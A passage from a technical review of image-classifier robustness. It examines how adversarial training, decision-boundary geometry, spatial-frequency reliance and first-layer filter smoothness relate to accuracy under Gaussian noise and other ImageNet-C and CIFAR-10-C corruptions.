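This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat out to ten times the distance to the nearest error. Purely random noise on ImageNet has to go nearly 400 times that distance, well beyond these measurements. The theorem is also hard to apply there. For a single random direction, its flatness condition requires the boundary to curve less tightly than a sphere of radius 750,000 times d. In one of the networks, Fawzi and colleagues estimated a curvature that met the condition for about n/1,000 dimensions,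 or roughly 150 on ImageNet. The √n rule may still hold for random noise, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later covered noise whose values are correlated between pixels. The harm from such noise depends on how much of it lies along the gradient, so two kinds of noise with the same length can differ greatly in effect. Independent pixel noise spreads its variance evenly over all directions, so its effect on a linear classifier depends on the gradient's length but not its pattern.

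### What the isoperimetric inequality implies

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the linear result to networks of any shape. Let E be the network's error set, and let μ, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of a certain image falls in E. The inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E is at most

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as in the linear formula. The median equals it when E is a half-space (everything on one side of a plane). No other shape with the same probability is farther from the noisy images. If the same probability were split among many small regions, more of the noisy images would be close to an error.

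*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a more general form of the inequality. For σ = 1, if a set has probability Φ(a), then the set of all points within distance η of it has probability at least Φ(a + η). An error set with probability 1% has a = −2.33, so extending it by 2.33 covers at least Φ(0), or half, of all noisy images. At σ = 0.1, the extension needed is 0.23. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits Sudakov and Tsirelson with the first proof, in 1974.

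Any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 therefore has an error within 0.23 of at least half of the noisy copies. The inequality does not guarantee an error that close to the clean image, which is at the center of the distribution, where noisy copies almost never land. Suppose a network misclassified everything more than 5.7 away from a certain CIFAR-10 image and nothing closer. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be misclassified, and the typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error. The clean image would still be 5.7 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance in the linear case. If σ then rose from 0.10 to 0.11, the typical noise length would become 6.1, and the network would misclassify nearly every noisy copy.

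Proving a similar bound for clean images requires knowing how they are distributed, and nobody has an exact description of the distribution of photographs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves such a bound for artificial data that lie on a sphere, where the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error for any network. Some adversarial examples do not depend on ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result that applies even to classifiers with no ordinary test error, whose adversarial examples come from the geometry of the problem alone.

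### How well trained networks fit the half-space picture

Ford and colleagues tested experimentally whether the linear formula also describes clean photographs. For each test image, they compared the σ that causes a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For a half-space, the distance is 2.33 times that σ. They used standard and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

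Most images lay close to the predicted line. On average, noise training increased the tolerable σ more than adversarial training did, while adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line. It failed in noise more often than it would have if its errors filled a half-space at the same distance.

The size of this departure is uncertain. PGD can miss the nearest error and so overestimate the distance, which could produce a departure in this direction. But Ford and colleagues limited the search to length 1 and recorded longer distances as 1, which makes any departure look smaller.

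For a single image, the half-space approximation can be close but inexact. A standard network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.05. If the errors filled a half-space, its boundary would be 0.11 from the image, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many misclassified noisy copies of this image. The copies were about 2.8 from the original and their average was only 0.33 away, but the network still misclassified it. We would expect this if the boundary is roughly flat, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary and keeps the part that crosses it.

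The half-space formula fits a photograph of a panda less well. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network classify the photograph as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an error at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were also a plane, the same noise would cross it in 38% of cases. Ford and colleagues do not report how often the noise produced that error.

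They also compared the networks with the isoperimetric limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running 200 steps of PGD from each copy. All five networks came close to the limit, so their errors were nearly as far from the noisy images as their error rates permitted. A network this close to the limit can move its errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that this is mainly what adversarial training did on CIFAR-10.

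Failed defenses offer some further support for the link. Researchers had proposed protecting ImageNet networks by compressing the input, reducing its bit depth or resizing it at random. Later work showed that these methods only made errors harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Ford and colleagues tested several of them with Gaussian noise and found no improvement, which is what the geometric account predicts for a defense that doesn't move the decision boundary.

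### Extending the picture to ImageNet-C

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on clean images at an error rate of 1%. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks of Chen and colleagues allow a harder test, because their training radius was 3 and the strongest noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38. The following calculation uses only numbers from these two papers, but appears in neither.

If the nearest error lies at least 3 away and the boundary is a plane, noise must reduce the margin by at least 3/0.38 = 7.9 standard deviations to cause an error, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 10¹⁵. Even if all 999 rival classes had a boundary at this distance, errors would be rarer than one in a hundred billion. At the mildest severity, the required reduction is 37.5 standard deviations. An image that is robust at distance 3 should therefore remain correctly classified under all the Gaussian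 noise in ImageNet-C, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassifies most of the noisy images.

This contradiction depends on how many of the images are robust at distance 3. Chen and colleagues report the adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy under attack as 36.11% twice, once for all 50,000 validation images and once for the shared images that both versions classify correctly when clean. The two figures cannot both be right, because the shared set leaves out thousands of images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. If 36.11% describes all images, the network must get at least 60% of the shared images right under attack, since few of the images it gets right under attack can lie outside the shared set. The same reasoning applies to the other two architectures.

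| Adversarially trained network | Shared images that survive the attack, if the figure covers all 50,000 | Shared images that survive, if the figure covers only these | Accuracy on shared images in Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | at least 50% | 22% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | at least 70% | 31% | 27% |
| ResNet-50 | at least 60% | 36% | 34% (perhaps 45%) |

In the half-space picture, accuracy in noise should be at least as high as the share of images that survive the attack. AlexNet meets this condition on both readings and GoogLeNet fails it on both. ResNet-50 clearly fails if the figure covers all images, which is how Chen and colleagues describe it when they first report it. If the figure covers only the shared images, ResNet-50 fails by less than three points, and correcting a likely misprint in its noise accuracy would remove the conflict. GoogLeNet is therefore the safer counterexample.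 It may have been trained poorly, but that does not matter here because the test compares two properties of the same network.

An attack of only seven steps can miss errors, so some of the surviving images may still have an error within distance 3. If the attack figures cover all images, a stronger attack would have to succeed on more than half of GoogLeNet's surviving images to lower the share that survive to the network's accuracy in noise, which seems unlikely. If the figures cover only the shared images, succeeding on about one in seven would be enough.

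The distance d and the noise level σ must use the same pixel scale, but Chen and colleagues do not state the scale of their radius. The value of 7.9 assumes that pixels run from 0 to 1, the usual convention for this kind of training. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.225 on ImageNet, before the first layer. If the radius applied to those rescaled values, it would equal about 0.68 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 1.8 standard deviations of the strongest noise. A single plane at that distance would cause errors in less than 4% of noisy images, still far below the measured rate. If the radius applied to a 0-to-255 scale, it would equal only 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale, and it is hard to believe that so small a change could reduce the standard ResNet-50 to 0.35% accuracy.

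Regardless of the scale, a single plane cannot cause errors in more than half of the noisy copies of a correctly classified image, because the clean image lies on the correct side and the noise is symmetric. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet misclassifies 73% of noisy images whose clean versions it classifies correctly. At these noise levels, the noisy copies must therefore cross several nearby boundaries or one that bends around the clean image.

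Clipping may add to the damage, because it makes the noise asymmetric. At σ = 0.38, it raises the average value of a black pixel to 0.15 and lowers that of a white one to 0.85, so the image loses some contrast. The half-space calculation does not include this systematic loss. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks recognize low-contrast images very poorly, so the effect could matter. However, it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the adversarially trained AlexNet classifies under 2% of the low-contrast images correctly but 56% of the noisy ones.

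Robustness close to an image probably need not extend to the distances that noise reaches. In their theory, Franceschi and colleagues assume an approximately flat boundary only within a stated radius of the image. Outside the ball that training covers, the boundary may bend, as in the artificial example where every error lies more than 5.7 away. The departure that Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is in the same direction but much milder. Han and colleagues found that their formula worked over a wider range of σ for more robust networks, but they had made those networks robust by penalizing large gradients, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

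### The exception on MNIST

Ford and colleagues call the adversarially trained MNIST network a special case because thresholding the input violates the assumption of linearity. When they confined the noise to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most, this network classified 47.1% of the images correctly, compared with 63.3% for the standard network. But it outperformed the standard network, 93.2% to 89.5%, when they moved the pixels around at random instead of changing their brightness.

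A simplified calculation shows why distance is misleading here. Suppose the network treats every value below 0.5 as black and every value above it as white. Moving all 784 pixels of a black-and-white digit 0.4 toward gray then has no effect, even though the change has an L2 length of 11.2. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has a smaller L2 length, about 8.4, but each pixel has a 4.8% chance of crossing the threshold, so about 37 pixels flip. The gradient at the clean image would be zero, so the linear formula would give an infinite distance to the boundary.

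## Spatial frequency: where noise outweighs the image

In a linear classifier, the harm from Gaussian noise depends on the length of the gradient but not on its pattern. This doesn't explain why standard networks have such long gradients. One proposed explanation is that they rely on high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. Fine detail is faint in photographs, so a network that relies on it must amplify it, which also amplifies the noise. If adversarial training moves a network toward coarser patterns, it should also protect the network against noise that was absent from training.

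### Images and noise as sums of waves

Any image is a sum of waves. A wave here is a pattern of soft light and dark stripes across the whole image, with its own spacing, direction, position and strength. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the value of a wave at pixel position r as

A cos(2πf r · k − φ).

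The vector k has length 1 and points across the stripes, f is the number of cycles per pixel, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and A sets their strength. The Fourier transform finds A and φ for every wave, and adding all the waves together restores the image exactly. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest vertical stripes have 112 cycles, alternating from one pixel to the next. Coarse waves carry the broad layout, such as sky above a dark shape, while fur, grass and crisp edges need fine ones.

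In photographs, the amplitude of a wave with frequency f falls roughly as 1/f, and its energy, the squared amplitude, as 1/f². *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) relies on this approximation. Under it, a wave at 56 cycles has about a sixteenth of the amplitude of one at 3.5 cycles. Gaussian noise has the same energy on average in every wave, whatever its spacing or direction, because the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at the others.

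The following example uses a grayscale 224 × 224 image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and whose energy follows the 1/f² rule exactly. The last two columns show the ratio of noise energy to image energy, before clipping, at the mildest and strongest noise levels of ImageNet-C.

| Cycles per image | Share of image energy | Share of noise energy | Noise ÷ image, σ = 0.08 | Noise ÷ image, σ = 0.38 |
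|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 32% | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 3.5–7 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 7–14 | 13% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 14–28 | 13% | 4% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 28–56 | 13% | 15% | 0.18 | 4.0 |
| above 56 | 15% | 80% | 0.84 | 19 |

Most of the noise energy is in fine waves because each octave (a doubling of frequency) contains four times as many waves as the one below. At σ = 0.08, the noise outweighs the image only above about 98 cycles, where waves are little more than two pixels long. At σ = 0.38, it outweighs the image above about 21 cycles, so any detail smaller than about 11 pixels is weaker than the noise.

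Rusak and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 fails at a median σ of about 0.10. At that noise level, the image in this example is still stronger than the noise in every wave longer than three pixels. The network therefore either depends heavily on the finest waves or reacts too strongly to noise in waves where the image is still stronger.

In the linear case, relying on fine detail makes a classifier more sensitive to noise. To gain as much margin from a typical wave at 56 cycles as from one at 3.5 cycles, the classifier must give the finer wave 16 times the weight. The noise is equally strong in both waves, so noise in the finer wave then moves the margin 16 times as far.

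### What networks can learn from fine detail

Yin and colleagues showed that fine detail carries a lot of information about the class. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing either the coarse or the fine waves. With only fine waves left, a network exceeded 50% accuracy on images in which people can see almost nothing unless the pixel values are rescaled. With only the coarsest waves left, the photographs became blobs of color, but accuracy was still above 30%.

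This proves that networks can use fine detail, but not that an ordinary network depends on it. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) removed frequencies from the training images, then tested the networks on unaltered images. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. An ImageNet network evidently doesn't need the finest detail, though it may still use it when present.

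### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues disturbed images with one wave at a time:

1. Choose a wave and scale it to a fixed L2 length.
2. Add it to each color channel of the test images, choosing at random whether to add or subtract it.
3. Measure the network's error rate on these images.
4. Color one point on a square map according to the error rate. The center of the map stands for the lowest frequencies and the edges for the highest.

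Repeating this for every wave fills in the map. On CIFAR-10, the length was 4 in each channel, a typical change of 0.125 per pixel. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and a network trained on Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies. Both did slightly worse than the standard network at the very lowest frequencies, so the small area of low error at the center of the map shrank.

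The ImageNet maps show the same contrast between a standard and a noise-trained ResNet-50, but they do not include an adversarially trained network. They also stop at 31 cycles per image in each direction, which leaves out the frequencies that contain more than 90% of the energy of Gaussian noise.

A single well-chosen wave can do more damage than random noise with more energy. On ImageNet, waves with a typical change of only 0.07 per pixel could push accuracy below 30%. Yin and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 averaged 44.9% accuracy across five levels of Gaussian noise, even the mildest of which has a larger typical change, 0.08 per pixel. The difference fits the geometric finding that a change in a random direction does little damage for its size.

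Yin and colleagues also filtered Gaussian noise to a band of frequencies, rescaled it to a length of 8 per channel and added it to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only high frequencies, the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks were far more accurate than the standard one. When it contained only the lowest frequencies, a 3-by-3 square of the 1,024 frequency components in each channel, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. Ordinary Gaussian noise has under 1% of its energy in those 9 components, so a network can lose robustness to them and still gain overall under Gaussian noise.

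### The losses on fog and contrast

The weakness at low frequencies matters more for fog, which adds a pale, slowly varying haze to the image. On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network of Yin and colleagues classifies 90% of foggy images correctly, the adversarially trained one 73% and the noise-trained one 72%. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. Relative to clean images, fog lowers accuracy by 6 points for the standard network, 15 for the adversarially trained network and 22 for the noise-trained network. On low-contrast images, the standard network classifies 82% correctly, the adversarially trained one 77% and the noise-trained one 57%.

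The losses are much larger in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which use only images that both versions of a network classify correctly when clean. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy, then the adversarially trained network's.

| Corruption | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 27.71% → 1.59% | 65.16% → 12.00% | 64.46% → 3.72% |
| Contrast | 18.07% → 1.94% | 79.00% → 22.34% | 61.50% → 3.40% |
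| Glass blur | 22.47% → 42.90% | 22.41% → 42.78% | 24.92% → 50.93% |
| Defocus blur | 23.93% → 27.51% | 39.11% → 26.00% | 52.42% → 37.40% |
| JPEG compression | 72.65% → 87.50% | 80.73% → 83.93% | 82.71% → 86.60% |

A shift toward low frequencies would explain why all three architectures lose most or nearly all of their accuracy on fog and contrast, and why all three gain on glass blur and JPEG compression, which mainly disturb fine detail. But it should also help against defocus blur, which removes fine detail, and against Gaussian noise. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 lose 13 and 15 points on defocus blur, and only AlexNet gains under Gaussian noise. The shift may well occur in all three networks, but it does not predict which of them will handle noise better.

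Contrast is also a doubtful example of a low-frequency corruption. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel toward the average brightness by the same proportion, which weakens every spatial frequency in the image equally. The change is concentrated at low frequencies only because the image's energy is. A network may therefore fail on low-contrast images because its features need strong input at any frequency, rather than because it relies on coarse patterns.

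The same trade-off appears without adversarial training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) describes a network trained to produce smooth activation maps in its first layer. It became more accurate on high-frequency corruptions but less accurate on fog, contrast, brightness and clean images. The researchers then trained one network for high-frequency corruptions and another, using images with altered contrast, for low-frequency ones. Averaging the two networks' predictions improved accuracy on corrupted images without lowering it on clean ones. A single network's lower accuracy on fog therefore does not prove that robustness to noise requires this loss.

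### Filtering out the noise is not enough

If noise harmed networks mainly through fine detail, filtering out that detail should prevent most of the harm. Yin and colleagues put such a low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50 and compared it with a standard network and a noise-trained one, adding the noise in memory.

| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 44.9% | 57.2% |
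| With low-pass filter | 70.8% | 49.0% | 40.3% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 47.4% |

The filter raises accuracy under noise by 4 points, while training on noise raises it by 25. The filter also reduces accuracy on clean images more than training on noise does, but this does not explain the difference, because under noise the filtered network keeps 69% of its clean accuracy, compared with 59% for the standard network and 94% for the noise-trained one.

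The gain is surprisingly small given how much noise the filter removes, and the filtered network still misclassifies half of the noisy images. The filter keeps a square of 45 × 45 frequency components out of 224 × 224, so only 4% of the noise energy gets through and the noise shrinks to a fifth of its length. This shortens the strongest noise in ImageNet-C from a calculated length of 147 to about 30, slightly less than the mildest noise without a filter. In the example spectrum, the image outweighs the strongest noise in about two thirds of the remaining components, and the four milder levels in nearly all of them.

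The linear formula suggests why. The filter removes the part of the gradient that responds to fine waves, but standard training doesn't keep the rest of the gradient short. Without fine detail, the network has to separate the classes by smaller differences in the coarse waves, and it can become very sensitive to them. Training on noise, by contrast, raises the loss whenever noise of any frequency moves an image across the boundary. Of the two possible reasons for ResNet-50's early failure, the more important therefore seems to be its excessive sensitivity to noise in waves where the image still dominates.

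The filter did better on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 74%. This 6-point gain is still less than half the gain from adversarial training and about a quarter of the gain from noise training.

### The failed "fog noise" experiment

If frequency content determined the effect of a corruption, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should protect a network against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of each spatial frequency in the changes that fog makes to CIFAR-10 images, then trained a network on random noise with those strengths.

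| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on "fog noise" | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, by 28 points at the highest. Yet the trained network's heat map showed that it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves, which are the components of fog.

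A spectrum shows how strong the waves are but not how they line up with one another or with the image. Real fog is a coherent haze that also makes the object behind it fainter, whereas random noise with the same spectrum has waves in random positions. Yin and colleagues add that low frequencies are harder to ignore than high ones, because photographs carry most of their information there. A network trained to ignore coarse waves may therefore also ignore information it needs to recognize the object.

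Maiya and colleagues read this experiment as claiming that training on low-frequency changes does not help against them, and they report the opposite for adversarial changes. Networks they trained against an adversary confined to a narrow frequency band withstood attacks in that band, including at low frequencies. The fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency waves and failed only on actual fog, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

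Training on waves can improve robustness when the waves cover the whole spectrum. Soklaski and colleagues added single waves of random frequency to AugMix, a method that trains on blends of altered copies of an image. This cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9% and hardly changed the error on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, performance improved most on the strongest noises and digital corruptions, except for contrast and impulse noise. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves of certain frequencies reliably predicts robustness to a corruption composed of them, and in the fog-noise experiment it clearly did not.

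### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Yin and colleagues tested another version of the frequency account, in which adversarial perturbations are high-frequency patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and computed the spectrum of the successful perturbations. Perturbations that fooled the standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, much like Gaussian noise, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum resembling that of natural images.

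The even spectrum of PGD perturbations is some of the best evidence for the frequency account. Because PGD follows the gradient, this evenness suggests that the standard network gives faint, fine waves as much weight as strong, coarse ones. The evenness may be partly an artifact, though. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign step in L∞ attacks turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

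An even spectrum also means that adversarial perturbations are not strictly high-frequency. The heat maps show that the standard network makes errors at nearly all frequencies, so an adversary who cannot use fine detail can use coarser waves instead. Yin and colleagues say this is why JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail, fails as a defense.

On larger images, perturbations are mainly low- to mid-frequency. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect the output of a ResNet-18. For CIFAR-10, these were high in the standard network and lower after adversarial training. For the larger images of TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they were already low to middling in the standard network, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Attacks restricted to one frequency gave a similar result. After adversarial training, the most harmful frequencies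 changed from high to low on CIFAR-10 but stayed the same on the other two datasets, where robustness improved across the spectrum.

The difference persisted when they used another architecture (VGG-16) or shrank the ImageNet images, so they conclude that the frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes this frequency to both the dataset and the network's frequency bias, and also finds Tiny ImageNet much more vulnerable to low-frequency changes. Yin and colleagues' evidence on adversarially trained networks comes entirely from CIFAR-10, so their account of a shift from high to low frequencies may not apply to ImageNet.

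### How wide a range of frequencies matters

People use a narrow range of spatial frequencies to recognize objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this range with critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. They converted ImageNet photographs to gray, reduced them to 20% of their original contrast and added noise in a one-octave band. For each of seven bands, they estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% on a 16-category task. A curve fitted to these thresholds describes the observer's channel, the range of frequencies in which noise interferes with recognition.

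For 14 people, the channel was 1.00 octave wide, covering roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise outside it hardly affected them. In the example spectrum, only 15% of Gaussian noise's energy falls in that octave, which may help explain why people tolerate grainy pictures so well. The channels of 76 networks were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so noise can disturb them at many frequencies where it hardly affects people.

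Adversarial training widens the channel further. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained with L2 radii from 0 to 5 and found that stronger adversarial training generally went with a wider channel, although the widest, at 5.98 octaves, was in a network trained with a radius of 1. This widening conflicts with the simple idea that adversarial training makes networks ignore high-frequency noise. Subramanian and colleagues see no contradiction with earlier work, because the channel remains centered on low frequencies as it widens.

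The low contrast of the test images could also explain why the adversarially trained networks' channel looks wider. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 3.40% of low-contrast images correctly, although in a harder task with 1,000 classes. If adversarially trained networks can barely recognize the test images before noise is added, a little noise in any band will push their accuracy below 50%, and their channel will look wide. Repeating the test at full contrast would show how much of the widening comes from adversarial training itself, though strong noise would then push some pixel values outside the allowed range.

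Channel width, center and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in adversarial accuracy among the adversarially trained networks. The more robust networks had wider channels and greater peak sensitivity to noise. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, and leave open whether the relationship is causal.

### Steering networks toward coarse patterns

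Experiments from 2025 and 2026 change the frequencies a network relies on and then measure its robustness, which is a more direct test than correlation. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on progressively sharper images to imitate newborns, who see poorly at first. On CIFAR-10, they blurred the images strongly for 13 passes through the data and less strongly for the next 27. The last 160 passes used sharp images, with occasional blurred ones so that the network would not forget them.

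With a ResNet-18, blurring reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.03% to 18.78%, with gains on Gaussian noise, impulse noise and other corruptions. On corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the error from 53.66% to 49.23%. Error on clean images rose by about 2 points on both datasets, and the CIFAR-10 network did worse when brightness or contrast changed. Blurring alone produced the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

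The order of the images seems to matter little. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, blurring a random 20% of the images throughout training gave a corruption error of 18.02%, compared with 17.58% for the progressive schedule. Random blurring also gave a slightly lower clean error. Most of the benefit evidently comes from training on blurred images at some point, although Raj and colleagues credit the lack of detail early in training.

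Adversarial training with an L2 limit did better than either, with a corruption error of 16.29%. Its advantage was much larger under attack by PGD, which succeeded against 54% of images for the standard network, 50% for the network trained on progressively sharper images and 21% for the adversarially trained one. Blurring thus provides most of adversarial training's benefit against ordinary corruptions on CIFAR-10, but very little of its benefit against an adversary.

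Blurring test images can also make a network's mistakes more like people's without retraining. Wolff and colleagues measured how closely a large CLIP model's errors fell on the same images as people's, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Blurring the images raised the score from 0.28 to 0.37. This shows that fine detail contributes to the differences between people and networks, but CLIP is not a standard convolutional network, and the score does not measure accuracy under noise.

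Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, separated frequency from robustness more sharply. They began with networks that were trained to match recordings of human brain activity and that withstand adversarial attacks better than standard networks. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of adversarial perturbation energy in the 28–56 cycle band (rank correlation 0.98) and with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87).

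Shao and colleagues then steered other networks toward these bands directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the chosen band intact and scrambled the positions of all the other waves. Favoring the 28–56 cycle band did not improve adversarial robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favoring low frequencies helped only modestly, although it changed the networks' frequency reliance far more than the brain recordings had. They conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main cause of the robustness. They did not study adversarial training or Gaussian noise, but the low-pass filter result on ImageNet is consistent with their conclusion, since changing which frequencies a network uses brought only a small part of the gain that training on noise did.

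## Filters and activation maps: how noise travels through the layers

The frequency experiments show which frequencies disturb a network, but not where inside it the disturbance grows or fades. Chen and colleagues examined the weights and found that adversarial training made the first-layer filters of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 smoother. The advantage of a smooth filter is that it passes more of the image than a rough filter with the same L2 norm. It passes just as much noise, so their proposal that smooth filters block pixel noise needs correcting.

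### Smoother filters after adversarial training

Each AlexNet learned its 64 first-layer filters separately, so filters in the same position need not resemble each other. Chen and colleagues therefore matched each standard filter to the adversarially trained filter with the highest Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the weights and ignores their size. Some pairs had a correlation of 0.93, others only 0.36. The standard filter was grainier in most pairs. The adversarially trained filters were also less varied, and their edge detectors were often black and white where the standard ones were colored.

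Total variation (TV) puts a number on the graininess by adding up the differences between neighboring weights. A row of weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 has a TV of 0.2, and the row 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 has a TV of 0.4. Chen and colleagues report these averages over the convolutional layers:

| Mean filter TV | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 110.20 | 36.53 | 18.35 |
| Adversarially trained | 63.59 | 22.79 | 19.96 |
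| Change | −42% | −38% | +9% |

The TV values are comparable within a column but not between columns, because TV depends on filter size. An 11 × 11 filter has 220 pairs of neighboring weights per color, while a 3 × 3 filter has only 12. Doubling every weight also doubles TV without changing the pattern. Chen and colleagues do not describe rescaling the filters before measuring TV, so part of the drop could come from smaller weights. The pictures of the filters suggest that the patterns also became smoother.

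In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, TV fell throughout the main layers. In ResNet-50, it fell in the first layer but rose on average, so some later layers must have become rougher or gained larger weights.

### Noise in the activation maps

Chen and colleagues then ran clean photographs and copies with noise of σ = 0.08 through both versions of AlexNet, and computed the TV of every activation map. In the first layer, noise raised the TV of most maps in the standard network but barely changed it in the adversarially trained one. The difference shrank in deeper layers, but the adversarially trained network still reacted less to the noise in the third and fifth layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smooth first-layer filters do most of the denoising.

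They show these plots only for AlexNet, the only one of the three architectures that clearly gained accuracy under Gaussian noise. The same plots for GoogLeNet would have been a harder test. If its first-layer maps also kept their TV under noise, their smoothness could not explain why AlexNet gained accuracy and GoogLeNet lost it.

### How much noise a filter lets through

Noise δ in a patch changes the output of a filter with weights w by w · δ. As with the gradient of a linear classifier, the change has a variance of

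σ²‖w‖².

Only the length of w matters here. Shuffling the weights of a smooth filter would make it rough but would not change the variance of the noise in its output.

Shuffling the weights does change the response to photographs, because neighboring pixels usually have similar values. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the pixels in a patch. The filter's response then varies from patch to patch with variance wᵀCw, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

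wᵀCw / (σ²‖w‖²).

An example with two pixels shows the effect. Suppose that each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs, that their correlation is 0.95, and that the noise has σ = 0.1. One filter adds the pixels and the other subtracts them, and both filters' weight vectors have length 1.

| | Sum filter | Difference filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
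| Variance from the image | 0.25² × (1 + 0.95) = 0.122 | 0.25² × (1 − 0.95) = 0.003 |
| Variance from the noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | about 12 | about 0.3 |

Both filters pass the same amount of noise, but the sum filter's output is mostly image, while the difference filter's is mostly noise. The ratio of image to noise is 39 times as high for the sum filter. A smooth filter with smaller weights would pass less noise, but it would weaken the image by the same proportion, and the next layer could amplify both again.

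The same reasoning applies to color. A photograph's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, while the noise in each is independent. A black-and-white edge detector weights the three colors similarly, so it works like the sum filter. Adversarial training may therefore have protected AlexNet partly by removing color from its edge detectors, which is a separate change from making them spatially smoother.

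The TV of an activation map is also a poor measure of how much noise the map contains. When the two filters slide along a row one pixel at a time, neighboring outputs share one pixel. The sum filter gives that pixel's noise the same sign in both outputs, so it cancels when we subtract one output from the other, and the noise in the difference has variance σ². The difference filter gives it opposite signs, which raises the variance to 3σ². The difference filter's noise therefore looks √3, or about 1.7, times as rough, although both maps contain equally strong noise. Smooth filters would produce smoother maps in this test even if they blocked no noise.

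A more direct test would be to subtract the clean map from the noisy one and compare the variance of the difference with that of the clean map. This would give the signal-to-noise ratio of each channel, and repeating it at each layer would show where the ratio falls.

### Smoother filters, lower accuracy

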